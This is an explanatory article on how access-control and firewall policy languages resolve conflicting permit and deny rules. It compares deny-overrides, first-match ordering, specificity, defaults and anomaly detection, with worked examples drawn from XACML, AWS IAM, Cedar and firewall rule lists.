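# Rule-combining algorithms in access-control and network policy languages

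## What a rule conflict is and what a combining algorithm does

In access control, administrators write a policy, which is a set of rules that permit or forbid actions on files, services and machines. A program checks every attempted action against the policy before allowing it. File servers, network firewalls and cloud platforms all use some form of this check. In a large policy, two rules will eventually conflict, with one permitting an attempted action and the other forbidding it. The program must still return one decision, so it uses a combining algorithm, a procedure that turns several results into one. Language designers have never agreed on which combining algorithm is best.

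Most of the names in common use come from *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a policy language from the industry standards body OASIS. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a committee draft from February 2026, keeps the same model and almost all of the vocabulary but no longer ties them to XML.

### Requests, rules and results

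A request is a question about whether a subject may perform one action on a resource in particular circumstances. The subject can be a person or a program. The circumstances are facts, such as the date and time, that belong to neither the subject nor the resource.

A rule pairs a condition with an effect. The condition is a true-or-false test on the facts of the request, and the effect is either permit or deny. If the condition holds, the rule applies and returns its effect. Otherwise it returns NotApplicable, which means that the rule has no bearing on the request, not that it refuses it. For example, a rule about reading files returns NotApplicable when someone tries to print one.

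A fourth result, Indeterminate, covers evaluations that fail. Suppose a rule denies access to anyone who is a credit risk, and the database of credit risks is down, so the condition can't be checked. In XACML the result depends on a setting that the policy author chooses for each fact the rule looks up. If the setting is on, a missing fact makes the rule Indeterminate. If it is off (the default), the missing fact counts as an empty collection of values, a simple match against it is false, and the deny rule becomes NotApplicable. OASIS warns about the credit-risk case in particular because in some systems people can use privacy controls to hide facts about themselves, and they would then gain access by hiding a fact that a deny rule depends on.

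A decision point evaluates the policy and returns one of the four results. An enforcement point in front of the resource then grants or refuses access based on that result.

With these terms the notion of a conflict becomes exact. For a request q, let App(q) be the set of rules whose conditions hold for q. The rules conflict on q when App(q) contains at least one permit rule and at least one deny rule. So a conflict is a matter of the rules and the request together. Two rules of opposite effect conflict on exactly those requests that satisfy both conditions, and if no possible request satisfies both, they never conflict, however contradictory they look on the page. (The literature's term for such a clash is a modality conflict. Lupu and Sloman, in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, also describe the case where one policy obliges a manager to do what another forbids.)

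A combining algorithm is a function from the results of all the rules to a single result. The same kind of function also combines the results of whole policies, one level up. Algorithms differ in how much input they need. Deny-overrides returns deny if any applicable rule denies, so it needs only the results, in any order. First-applicable returns the result of the first rule that applies, so it also needs the rules' order. An algorithm that gives priority to the more specific rule has to compare the rules' conditions, because the results alone do not show which rule is narrower.

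### Why policies hold rules that disagree

Some rule conflicts are slips that a careful author would have avoided. But much of the overlap between rules comes from the ordinary way organisations write them, and authors create some of it on purpose.

Exceptions are the clearest case of a rule conflict. OASIS gives the example of a company that lets all vice presidents see unpublished financial data except Joe, whose title is only ceremonial and who can be indiscreet. The policy writer creates one rule that permits vice presidents and another that denies Joe, and the two conflict, as intended, whenever Joe requests the data. OASIS would prefer the writer to split the group into vice presidents and ceremonial vice presidents and write rules for each. This removes the conflict but requires control over group membership records, which the policy writer may not have.

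Overlap is hard to avoid in large systems, even without exceptions. Damianou, Bandara and colleagues (2002) point out in *A Survey of Policy Specification Approaches* that such systems may contain millions of users and resources. Nobody can write rules for each of them, so policy authors write rules for groups and for groups inside groups, such as sections within departments within sites in different countries. A person at the bottom of this hierarchy can inherit rules from every level above and may also belong to other groups. Two rules that each make sense for their own group can still conflict when someone belongs to both groups.

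Rules can also conflict because different people write them. In a large enterprise, the IT, human resources, legal and finance departments may each manage part of one security policy. The owner of personal information may set some of the terms for disclosing it, while the company that holds it sets others. The ACAL draft gives a medical example with four rules, and OASIS notes that different administrators might have written them independently. Patients may read their own records. Parents and guardians may read the records of patients under 16. A primary care physician may write to the medical parts of a record, provided that the patient gets an email about it. Administrators may neither read nor write the medical parts. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but an administrator can also be a patient. When she asks to read the medical part of her own record, the first rule permits it and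 the last denies it.

Rules also stay in force after the circumstances that prompted them have changed. Damianou and colleagues define policies as persistent, so a one-off command to perform an action does not count as one. OASIS describes an engineering department in which everyone except secretaries may change the source code. The department merges with another, where the people who should fall under the same exception have the title of administrative assistant. The old deny rule misses them, and they gain access that nobody meant to give. OASIS considers such problems easy to avoid while one person administers all the policies, but something to guard against explicitly once several people do. The quick repair is to add another deny rule, and after some years of such repairs a policy reflects the order in which problems came up more than any plan.

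### One request, several decisions

A small example shows how much hangs on the algorithm. A company keeps its work in a folder called "projects", which contains a subfolder called "apollo", and a rule about a folder covers everything beneath it. Contractors count as staff. Dana is a contractor. The policy has three rules:

- Rule A permits staff to read "projects".
- Rule B denies contractors the same.
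- Rule C permits Dana to read "apollo".

Dana asks to read a file in "apollo". Rule A applies because Dana is staff, rule B because Dana is a contractor, and rule C because it names Dana and the subfolder. Rules A and C permit the request, and rule B denies it.

| Scheme | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | B denies, and one denial is enough |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | A permits (so does C), and one permission is enough |
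| First-applicable, order A, B, C | Permit | A comes first and applies |
| First-applicable, B at the top | Deny | B comes first and applies |
| Most-specific-takes-precedence | Permit | C concerns one person and one subfolder, so it beats A and B |
| Exactly one rule may apply | Error | Three rules apply |

XACML offers the scheme in the last row only for combining whole policies, under the name only-one-applicable. To use it here, the policy author would put each rule in its own policy, and the result would be Indeterminate. *Combining algorithms*, documentation from the authorization software vendor Axiomatics, contains a similar exercise with three rules that yield permit, deny and NotApplicable. There too, the decision depends on the algorithm, with permit under permit-overrides and first-applicable, and deny under deny-overrides.

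The right decision depends on what the people who wrote the rules intended, which the text of the three rules does not show. If a manager brought Dana onto the Apollo project last week and wrote rule C for that purpose, deny-overrides keeps Dana from doing the job. If instead a client insists that no outsider see the folder, and rule C is left over from when Dana was an employee, every scheme that permits the request leaks the file.

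The algorithm also determines which rules can affect a decision. Contractors are staff, so rule A covers every request that rule B covers, and under permit-overrides B never changes a decision. Under deny-overrides, C has no effect while Dana remains a contractor, because B covers every request that C covers. In the order A, B, C, rule A decides every request that any of the three covers, so B and C have no effect. All three rules matter only if the more specific rule takes precedence or the author lists them in the order C, B, A. A reader therefore needs to know the algorithm as well as the rules to tell what the policy is.

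### When no rule applies

Suppose Dana tries to delete the file instead of reading it. All three rules concern reading, so all three give NotApplicable and there is no conflict to resolve. Deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable all return NotApplicable, whatever the order of the rules. Whether Dana can delete the file depends on a separate choice, the default decision. Default deny refuses any request that no rule covers, and default permit allows it.

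In XACML, the enforcement point can supply the default. A deny-biased enforcement point grants access only when it receives a permit, while a permit-biased one refuses access only when it receives a deny. OASIS does not define how a basic enforcement point handles NotApplicable, but it strongly recommends including a policy with a deny effect so that the decision point returns deny instead of NotApplicable.

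Many web servers do the opposite and treat NotApplicable as permission. OASIS considers this safe only under strict conditions, because the rules must then match every possible spelling of a resource's name. Web addresses allow a percent sign and a code in place of a character, so a server may treat "%70rojects" and "projects" as the same folder. If the policy compares names letter by letter, rule B doesn't match the encoded spelling and returns NotApplicable, so the contractor gets access to the folder under default permit. Under default deny, the same mismatch would at worst refuse someone who should have access.

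Precedence and default are easy to confuse because the word "deny" is used for both. Two of the standard algorithms add to the confusion by fixing both choices at once. Deny-unless-permit returns permit if any rule permits and deny otherwise, so its default is deny, but a permission wins any conflict. Permit-unless-deny returns deny if any rule denies and permit otherwise, even when the relevant deny rule fails with an error. Axiomatics recommends both for the top level of a policy structure, where a program needs a definite yes or no.

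Under deny-unless-permit, Dana can read the file because rule A permits it, but cannot delete it. Under permit-unless-deny, Dana cannot read the file because rule B denies it, but can delete it because no rule covers deletion. To refuse both requests, a company needs both deny-overrides, to resolve the conflict between rules A and B, and default deny, to handle requests that no rule covers.

### Six answers to a conflict

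Designers have dealt with conflicts in six main ways. Some let a prohibition always override a permission, so that nobody can undo a ban by adding a permission somewhere else. Firewalls typically apply the first matching rule, in an order the author sets. Others give priority to the more specific rule, so that an exception like rule C works wherever it stands in the list. XACML has the policy's author name an algorithm for each policy. More mathematical approaches return the conflict as a distinct result that an outer policy can deal with. Some researchers prefer to find the overlaps before any request arrives, so that the authors can repair them.

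These camps disagree about practical matters, such as whether a decision stays predictable when somebody adds a rule or a fact goes missing, and whether people who read a policy can work out what it will decide. Mistakes in deployed firewalls and cloud accounts are evidence on the second question. Rules that command actions raise a different problem. If one rule orders a server backup when some event occurs and another forbids it, refusing is no longer the cautious choice it was for Dana's file, because a missed backup does harm too. Makers of AI agents now face the same problem. An agent's harness, the program that runs a language model's tool calls, has to combine rules that allow and deny those calls, but many of the agent's standing instructions are plain sentences with no exact condition to test.

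## The case for letting a prohibition always win

Under deny-overrides, one denial outweighs any number of permissions. This looks like an application of an older idea in computer security, the fail-safe default. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists it among eight design principles, credits it to E. Glaser, and words it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A system that follows the principle refuses access unless a rule permits it.

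### What the fail-safe default leaves open

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that nobody will think carefully about every object in a large system, and that refusing access is safer for the neglected ones. They also pointed out that a faulty rule for excluding people usually lets them in, which can go unnoticed because people don't normally try to do what they aren't supposed to do. A fault in a rule for granting access is usually found quickly, because someone is refused and complains.

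All of this concerns the default decision and doesn't settle what should happen when one rule permits and another denies. Deny-unless-permit fully satisfies the principle, but under it a permit overrides a deny in every conflict. Read strictly, the principle even counts against having deny rules at all, because a deny rule that fails lets people in.

The point about neglected objects doesn't apply to conflicts either. When two rules conflict over a request, somebody has already decided to permit it, either individually or as part of a group of similar requests. Deny-overrides therefore needs a further argument that following the prohibition is the better choice in a conflict.

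Under default deny, the system refuses any request that no rule permits, so a deny rule can change the outcome only for requests that some rule permits. If permissions win every conflict, the deny rule can't change those outcomes either, and it has no effect unless an outer policy treats deny and NotApplicable differently. A prohibition is therefore useful under default deny only if it sometimes overrides a permission. This doesn't show that it should always win, because a prohibition can also sometimes win when rule order or specificity decides conflicts.

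### Why a prohibition might deserve to win every time

The best argument for letting a prohibition always win builds on the difference in how wrong grants and wrong refusals come to light. Take a request on which two rules conflict, and let p be the probability that the company would want to refuse it. Let G be the total loss from a wrong grant and R the total loss from a wrong refusal. Granting the request loses p × G on average and refusing it loses (1 − p) × R, so refusal is better whenever p is greater than R / (R + G).

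Suppose a wrong refusal costs $100 a day and an administrator fixes it within a day, while a wrong grant costs only $10 a day but nobody notices it for 90 days. Then R is 100 and G is 900, and refusing has the lower expected cost whenever p, the chance that the prohibition is right, is above 10%. Some wrong grants also can't be undone, such as when an outsider has copied a file. These numbers are invented, and different ones would change the threshold. If a manager wrote the permission as a deliberate exception, like rule C for Dana, p may be well under 10%.

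Companies also want some limits that no local author can lift. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* describes a photo-sharing service whose users choose who can see their photos. The service forbids anyone but the owner to act on a photo tagged "private". Jane shares an album with her friends, forgetting that it contains a photo of a receipt that has this tag. Her permission covers the photo, but the service's prohibition overrides her permission, so her friend Alice can't open the photo. The people who run the service can be sure that this limit holds without knowing what Jane has shared or will share later.

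The order of the rules doesn't affect the result under deny-overrides. With default deny, the system grants exactly the requests that at least one rule permits and no rule denies. Reordering the rules doesn't change which requests those are, so several departments can add rules without agreeing on where each one goes in a list. This is an advantage over first-applicable, but not over permit-overrides, which doesn't depend on order either.

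### How AWS evaluates a request

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses deny-overrides in its Identity and Access Management system (IAM), but surrounds the rule with several layers of policy. *Evaluation logic*, which AWS wrote for its notification service, describes the basic logic. Requests are denied by default unless they come from the resource's owner. An allow overrides that default, and an explicit deny, which comes from a rule that denies the request, overrides any allow. The order of the policies doesn't matter. AWS calls a refusal an implicit deny when it happens only because nothing allowed the request.

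A company that groups its AWS accounts into an organisation can add two layers of policy. Service control policies limit what its users may do, and resource control policies limit what anyone may do with its resources. If the resource has no policy of its own, AWS allows an action only if the user's policies and both organisation layers allow it and none of them explicitly denies it. Let U, S and R be the sets of requests that the user's policies, the service control policies and the resource control policies allow, and let D be the set that any of them explicitly denies. AWS then grants the requests in U ∩ S ∩ R that are not in D. An administrator can add another set to the intersection with a permissions boundary, which, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, sets the maximum that the user's own policies can grant.

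An organisation can impose a central limit either by writing an explicit deny or by leaving the action out of what its policies allow. The second way needs no deny rule, only a requirement that every layer allow the action, which weakens the claim that central limits call for deny-overrides.

The two ways come apart once a resource has a policy of its own. For most resources AWS needs only one allow within an account, either in the user's policy or in the resource's. (The policies that control who can take on a role and who can use an encryption key are exceptions, and must contain the allow themselves.) If the resource's policy grants access directly to the user, AWS disregards an implicit deny in the user's own policy or permissions boundary. An explicit deny still wins. Suppose Dana wants to read a stored file and the organisation's policies allow it:

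| Dana's own policy | Dana's permissions boundary | Policy on the storage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | None | Permit |
| No allow | Allow | None | Deny |
| Allow | No allow | None | Deny |
| No allow | No allow | Allows Dana by name | Permit |
| Allow | Explicit deny | Allows Dana by name | Deny |

If an administrator tries to keep Dana out by omitting the action from the boundary, the owner of the storage may still let Dana in. An explicit deny in the boundary prevents this, so an explicit prohibition in AWS does more than restate the default.

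### How Cedar evaluates a request

AWS also developed Cedar, an open-source language in which programmers write the access rules for their own applications. Each rule, called a policy, either permits or forbids. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) specify that the language allows a request if the request satisfies the conditions of at least one permit policy and no forbid policy, and denies it otherwise.

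Cutler and colleagues illustrate the policy language Cedar with an application for to-do lists. One policy permits any user to create a list, and another forbids interns to create one. When Aaron, an intern, tries to create a list, both policies apply and Cedar denies the request. Cutler and colleagues also wrote a formal model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that Cedar always denies a request if any forbid policy evaluates to true, and that it allows a request only if some permit policy evaluates to true.

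To save time, Cedar evaluates only the stored policies whose named user and resource could match the request. Under deny-overrides, missing a relevant permit policy could at worst cause a wrong refusal, but missing a forbid policy could let Cedar grant access that the rules prohibit. Cutler and colleagues therefore also proved that any policy left out could not have applied. For this to hold, Cedar must always evaluate prohibitions that name no particular user or resource, such as the one on private photos.

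### When the prohibition itself fails

A policy can also produce an error, for example because it refers to a fact missing from the request. Cedar skips such a policy and decides using the others. According to Cedar's documentation, the designers considered denying the request after any error but decided against it, because adding one faulty policy to an application that works well with 100 policies could make it refuse every request.

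Skipping a faulty permit policy is safe in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, because someone loses access and complains, but skipping a faulty forbid policy removes the prohibition. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post on mistakes in writing Cedar policies, gives an example. One policy permits everyone to connect to every endpoint, and another forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a field called "viaAdminNetwork" is true. For calls from outside the administrators' network, the application leaves the field out instead of setting it to false, as the programmer assumed it would. The forbid policy then fails with an error, so Cedar skips it and the first policy lets the outsider in.

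The proof that forbid beats permit is still correct here, because it covers only forbid policies that evaluate to true, and this one never did. The policy's author can fix the policy by first checking that the field exists. Cedar also has a validator that catches this kind of mistake in advance by comparing policies with a description of the application's data. Cedar reports errors along with its decision, so the application can also refuse any request that causes an error. Unless someone takes one of these extra steps, the request goes through.

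Other engineers have recently done the opposite. In July 2026 Cerbos (2026), which makes a different authorization engine, announced that it planned to change how deny rules handle errors. If evaluating a condition caused an error, the engine had been treating the condition as false, even in deny rules. Under the new plan, it would treat the condition as true in deny rules, so that the prohibition would apply. Cerbos's August release describes a strict mode in which an error denies only the affected action. This addresses much of the concern that one faulty policy could shut down an application, though a prohibition that covers every action and causes an error on every request still would. A code change titled *xds/rbac* for gRPC, a framework for calls between programs, likewise makes the response to an error depend on whether the policy allows or denies.

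### Exceptions, lockouts and emergencies

Deny-overrides makes exceptions awkward. In an example from Cedar's documentation, one policy permits Jane to do anything with a particular photo of Kevin's. Another forbids anyone but the owner from viewing photos tagged "Private", as this one is. Jane can't view the photo, even though the permission specifically names her and the photo. Similarly, Dana's manager can't let Dana in by writing rule C, because only someone with authority over rule B can add the necessary exception.

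A defender would answer that the scheme is meant to do this. If a client insisted on keeping contractors out, an exception should need the consent of whoever answers to the client. That person can also delegate part of the decision, for instance by forbidding contractors to read the folder unless they belong to an approved group, and letting managers choose its members. This works if the author of the ban foresaw exceptions, but it works badly if the ban was only a rough guess at what contractors need and its author has since left the company.

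A prohibition can also cover far too much. A Cedar forbid policy with no conditions and no named user, action or resource refuses every request, and no permit policy can override it. Prohibitions apply to administrators too. In an invented example from Barking Iguana's *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works*, a blog post for people studying for an AWS exam, a developer with full administrator permissions can't create an access key because an organisation-level policy explicitly denies it. If policy changes are themselves subject to the policies, a mistake like this can be impossible to undo from inside the system. Under deny-overrides, an intruder who can write one prohibition can also stop authorised people from using information, which Saltzer and Schroeder counted as a security violation.

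The reply to this objection is mostly administrative. A company can limit who writes broad prohibitions, keep a way to change the policies that isn't itself subject to them, and test each new rule before it takes effect. One Cloud Please recommends testing both that the right people get access and that the wrong people are refused, and AWS and Cedar offer tools for analysing policies in advance. Permit-overrides has the opposite danger, since one careless permission can open everything, and the people who gain access have little reason to report the mistake.

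Emergencies are harder because there is no time to edit a rule. Suppose a hospital forbids doctors to open the records of patients outside their care, and an unconscious patient arrives. A separate rule permitting access in emergencies would lose to the prohibition. The hospital has to write the exception into every prohibition that might block access, or build an override, which engineers call a "break glass" procedure, to bypass the combining algorithm.

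If people could use an override unnoticed, it would soon replace the rule, so each use should be recorded. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with an alarmed emergency exit that outsiders can't enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a step that someone must complete before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the need is real. A hospital could ask the doctor for a reason, grant access to the record at once, and review the case the next day. This discourages misuse by employees who expect to be questioned. It is less effective against intruders because, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a clever attacker can erase records of tampering stored inside the system.

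An override also has to work when it is needed. One Cloud Please describes a permit policy meant to allow a login either from the main site or by a special emergency account, but the policy misspells the name of the emergency attribute. Cedar checks the second condition only if the first is false, so the policy works until the main site is unavailable, and then it refuses the emergency account. The error stays hidden until it does the most harm, so an argument for deny-overrides based on the harm of wrong decisions can't rely on every wrong refusal being noticed quickly.

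Ordinary refusals also do harm. Someone who can't open a file may ask an administrator for help, or may borrow a colleague's password or get a copy by email. Those workarounds leave the company with a hidden wrong grant that no policy controls. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability was that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely use it correctly. A defender of deny-overrides can reply that workarounds are a reason to write fewer and narrower prohibitions, not to let permissions override them. I think that reply is fair, but R in the calculation above still includes more than a day's lost work. People can also fix a mistaken refusal faster if they can find the rule that caused it, and Cedar returns the identifiers of the forbid policies that decided the request.

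### Where a permission should win

Permit-overrides is the reasonable choice when each permission is enough by itself to justify access and the prohibitions only describe what is usual. For example, the medical rules in OASIS's ACAL draft conflict when an administrator who may not read medical records asks to see her own as a patient. If patients have a right to their records, her job shouldn't take it away. A hospital could let the permission win here and keep deny-overrides everywhere else.

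Letting a permission win suits resources for which a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful grant, such as evacuation plans. If a wrongful refusal does 900 units of harm and a wrongful grant does 100, refusing is worthwhile only when the prohibition is more than 90% likely to be right.

Some software lets its operator choose whether prohibitions or permissions take priority. One example is NVIDIA's Permission Service, which uses Cedar's policy language. NVIDIA's *Writing Cedar policies for Permission Service* lists forbid over permit as the default, while its *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes the priority as a configured setting. Under default deny, prohibitions no longer change any decision once permissions take priority, so existing prohibitions are worth reviewing before making that change.

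## The case for letting the order of the rules decide

Firewalls usually use first-applicable, known there as first match, under which the first rule that matches a request determines the result, whether it permits or prohibits. Dana's manager could then grant access to the Apollo folder by placing the exception above the ban on contractors, without changing the ban.

A firewall stands between two networks and accepts or denies each packet, a small unit of data with a header that gives its sender and destination. *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) lists the header fields that rules test most often as the protocol and the addresses and ports of the sender and the destination. A port is a number that identifies a service on a computer, such as 80 for unencrypted web pages. The firewall compares the packet with each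 rule in order and applies the action of the first rule whose fields all match. If no rule matches, it applies a default decision, usually deny.

### What a list does well

In an ordered list, an author can nest exceptions to any depth. To block a network but allow one computer on it, while still blocking one port on that computer, the author writes three rules with the narrowest first. Under deny-overrides, the same policy needs a deny rule whose condition states the exceptions.

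A list can also imitate the schemes in which one effect always wins. Putting all the deny rules before all the permit rules gives the same decisions as deny-overrides, and the reverse order gives the same decisions as permit-overrides. A company that needs a few absolute limits can put them at the top, restrict who may edit that part of the list, and let order settle everything else.

An ordered list always gives one answer if every packet matches at least one rule. Jhumka (2018) states this as a theorem in *Simple Firewalls*, a set of lecture slides: every possible packet is either accepted or discarded, never both. A final rule that matches everything meets the condition. Deny-overrides with a default also always gives one answer, but choosing the more specific rule does not, because sometimes neither of two conflicting rules is narrower than the other.

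Evaluation can also be fast, because the firewall stops at the first match. Under deny-overrides, the program must establish that no deny rule applies before it can permit a request. An administrator can speed up a list further by moving the rules for the most common traffic towards the top, as long as this doesn't change any decisions.

In some packet filters, the last matching rule decides. OpenBSD's pf works this way unless an earlier matching rule has the keyword "quick", which ends the search. Without that keyword, last match gives the same decisions as first match on the reversed list. Authors therefore write the general rule first and its exceptions below it, and a rule added at the bottom overrides everything above it.

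### Four ways for two rules to interfere

The drawback of first match is that a rule's effect depends on the rules above it. Each rule decides only those packets that it matches and no earlier rule does. If earlier rules match every packet that a rule matches, that rule has no effect.

Ehab Al-Shaer and Hazem Hamed turned this into a method for finding mistakes. They began with single firewalls, in work that includes *Modeling and Management of Firewall Policies*, and later extended it to networks with several. They use the word "anomaly" for a suspicious relation between rules. Four of their anomalies concern two rules in one list, here called i and j, with i above j:

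| Anomaly | Packets the rules match | Actions | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Rule i matches everything that j matches | Different | Error |
| Generalisation | Rule j matches everything that i matches, and more | Different | Warning |
| Correlation | Each matches some packets that the other matches and some that it doesn't | Different | Warning |
| Redundancy | One rule matches everything that the other matches | Same | Error |

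If the narrower rule comes first, it is redundant, and so safe to remove, only if no rule between the two has the opposite action and matches some of the same packets. A fifth anomaly, irrelevance, occurs when the traffic a rule describes never passes through the firewall.

The list below contains all five. The firewall connects an office, a separate network with the company's web server, and the internet. The notation 10.1.1.0/24 means the 256 addresses that begin with 10.1.1. The default decision is deny.

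| Rule | Action | Source | Destination | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | 10.1.1.7 | Any | 80 | Keep the reception computer off the web |
| 2 | Accept | 10.1.1.0/24 | Any | 80 | Let the office use the web |
| 3 | Accept | Any | 10.2.0.5 | 80 | Open the web server to everyone |
| 4 | Deny | 203.0.113.9 | 10.2.0.5 | 80 | Block a known attacker |
| 5 | Accept | 198.51.100.0/24 | 10.2.0.5 | 80 | Let a partner company use the web server |
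| 6 | Accept | 10.1.1.0/24 | 10.1.1.50 | 9100 | Let the office use its printer |

Rule 2 is a generalisation of rule 1, which is how people write exceptions in a first-match list. The office can browse except from the reception computer, as the list's author wanted.

Rules 1 and 3 are correlated. They overlap only on packets from the reception computer to the company's own web server. The list denies these packets, but the stated purposes of the two rules don't show whether anyone intended that. Al-Shaer and Hamed issue a warning here because the order of the rules implies an action that no rule states explicitly.

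Rule 3 shadows rule 4. Somebody wrote rule 4 correctly to block an attack but added it below rule 3, which already accepts the attacker's packets, so rule 4 has no effect. Rule 5 is redundant because rule 3 already lets the partner in. Rule 6 is irrelevant because office computers reach the office printer without crossing the firewall.

Redundancy is the one classification in the table that seems too strict. Al-Shaer and colleagues count it as an error because extra rules slow the firewall down, though they admit that people sometimes prefer to have redundant rules. Suppose the company later closes its server to the public by deleting rule 3. Rule 5 then keeps the partner connected, which may be why someone wrote it. But if nobody remembers rule 5, the partner can still reach a server that the company believes it has closed.

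### What a swap changes

Swapping two neighbouring rules with different actions changes the decision for exactly those packets that match both rules and no earlier rule. Swapping rules 3 and 4 therefore affects only packets from 203.0.113.9 to the web server. The swap fixes the shadowing error, and the block now works as an ordinary exception.

Swapping rules that aren't adjacent is riskier. Suppose the company decides that the reception computer should be able to reach the company's web server. Rules 1 and 3 conflict over those packets and rule 1 is on top, so the administrator swaps them. But rule 1 is now below rule 2, which accepts all web traffic from the office, so the reception computer can reach the entire web. The administrator should have moved rule 3 to the top and left rule 1 above rule 2.

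Mayer and co-authors, in work on tools for querying firewalls, warn that a correct rule in the wrong place can cause a security breach. They also consider lists that alternate between passing and dropping packets hard to understand with more than a handful of rules. This weakens the claim that anyone can read a list from top to bottom. A reader can easily trace one packet that way, but to work out which packets rule 40 decides, the reader has to exclude every packet that the 39 rules above it match.

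### What a comparison of pairs misses

Al-Shaer and Hamed compare rules two at a time, but several rules can together hide another. Suppose one rule accepts web traffic from the lower half of the office's addresses, a second accepts it from the upper half, and a third, below them, denies it from the whole office. The third rule never takes effect. A pairwise check reports two generalisations, which are only warnings, and misses the error. *FAME* (2010), a paper on a later tool for managing firewall anomalies, notes this limitation. *Detection of Conflicts in Security Policies*, by Basile, Casalino and colleagues, describes a classification that covers any number of rules. In this classification, a hidden rule is redundant if all the rules that hide it share its action, and shadowed if at least one has a different action.

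Two rules can also interfere even if no packet matches both. To open a TCP connection, two computers exchange three packets, the second of which is the server's reply. In an example from Basile and colleagues, one rule denies such replies from outside, to defend against floods of packets, and another allows an inside computer to connect to an outside server. The connection fails because the first rule blocks the server's reply. To find this mistake, a tool has to know how TCP works as well as which packets each rule matches.

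### Firewalls in series

A packet in a large network may cross two or three firewalls, and it arrives only if all of them accept it. So even when each firewall uses first match, the series behaves like deny-overrides, and a permission in one firewall cannot undo a denial in another.

Al-Shaer and colleagues call the firewall nearer the sender "upstream" and the one nearer the destination "downstream". Shadowing between the two means that the upstream firewall blocks traffic that the downstream one accepts. In the reverse case, called spurious traffic, the upstream firewall accepts traffic that the downstream one blocks. Nothing forbidden reaches its destination, but the packets needlessly cross part of the network and make it easier for an attacker to overload the network. Redundancy means that the downstream firewall blocks traffic that the upstream one has already blocked.

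Suppose the company puts a second firewall in front of the web server and has it accept only packets from the office's addresses to ports 80 and 443 (the port for encrypted web pages). The first firewall accepts the partner's packets under rule 3, but the second denies them, so they are spurious. The first firewall has no rule for port 443, so it denies the office's packets to that port by default and they never reach the second.

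Correlated rules in different firewalls cause problems even when both rules accept. If the upstream rule accepts packets from one office to anywhere, and the downstream rule accepts packets from anywhere to one server, only packets from that office to that server get through. Al-Shaer and colleagues checked all 24 combinations of set relation and action for two rules in different firewalls and found that 15 produce an anomaly.

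Because of the way the firewalls combine, their method adds a new accept rule to every firewall on the path, but a new deny rule only to the one nearest the sender. This is efficient, but the prohibition then depends on one firewall. A second deny rule further along would be redundant by their definition, yet it would still protect the server if somebody made a mistake in the first firewall. They let administrators keep an anomaly on purpose, for instance to block some traffic temporarily.

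### Twelve administrators and a detection tool

Al-Shaer and colleagues built these checks into a program, the Firewall Policy Advisor, and ran it on real rules from their university and from local companies. They report that it found many anomalies that people had missed when checking by eye, but give no count.

They then gave 12 network administrators of varying experience two exercises. Each person received a set of security requirements and wrote rules to meet them, first for one firewall and then for a network with three. The answers averaged 40 rules for the single firewall and 90 for the network. The researchers ran the tool on each answer and calculated the number of anomalies as a share of all the rules:

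| Experience | One firewall | Three firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | About 8% | About 18% |
| Intermediate | About 13% | About 26% |
| Beginner | About 27% | About 39% |

For an expert, that is about three anomalies in 40 rules and 16 in 90. Al-Shaer and colleagues call these figures a margin of error. That overstates them, because redundant and spurious rules, which were common at every level of experience, don't let a forbidden packet reach its destination. The gaps between the levels are also rough, since the test had 12 people spread over three levels. Even experts working from clear requirements had trouble writing an ordered list without anomalies. Nobody in the test used another combining algorithm, so the results don't show whether one would be easier.

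The tool also helps administrators add rules. In each firewall, it places a new rule above every rule that matches a wider set of packets and below every rule that matches a narrower one, in effect using specificity to choose the order. It can't order two correlated rules this way, since neither is narrower, so it leaves them to the administrator. On a computer with a 400 MHz processor, the tool took at most about a quarter of a second to analyse a list of up to 90 rules.

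### Numbers instead of positions

A single list is awkward when several teams add to it, because they have to agree on where each rule goes. One remedy is to give each rule or policy a priority number. Kubernetes, a system for running software across clusters of machines, does this in its AdminNetworkPolicy, where the policy with the lower number takes precedence. Each team can use its own range of numbers and leave gaps for later additions.

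Two teams can still choose the same priority number, and Basile and colleagues point out that conflicts between rules with the same priority may remain unresolved. Giving every rule a different number resolves all conflicts, but they consider it difficult to choose numbers that match the policy's intended meaning. Google Cloud's firewall uses deny-overrides for ties, so a deny rule beats an allow rule with the same number.

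### Writing the policy without an order

Gouda and Liu, in *Structured firewall design*, propose that people stop writing ordered lists and let a program generate them. In their view, someone writing a list directly will find it hard to put the rules in the right order, consider all types of traffic, and keep the list short. In their method, the administrator draws a firewall decision diagram, and a program converts it into a list that makes the same decisions.

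Each node in the diagram tests one header field, and each branch from it has a set of values for that field. According to Jhumka, the sets on a node's branches must not overlap and must together include every possible value. Every packet therefore follows exactly one path to a decision, so there are no conflicts, and the order of the branches doesn't matter.

In *quiz 9&10* (2008), Gouda gives students a firewall diagram small enough to work by hand. Each packet has two fields, x and y, with values from 0 to 9. The first node tests x. If x is 0, 1, 4, 5, 8 or 9, the firewall accepts the packet. If x is 2, 3, 6 or 7, a second node tests y. The firewall then discards the packet if y is 3 or 4 and accepts it otherwise.

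To produce a list, the program marks one branch at each node "all" and handles that branch last. By then, earlier rules have dealt with the packets on the other branches, so the marked branch's rule can match every value of the field. If the program marks the accepting branch at both nodes, the result is:

1. If x is 2, 3, 6 or 7 and y is 3 or 4, discard.
2. If x is 2, 3, 6 or 7, accept.
3. Accept everything.

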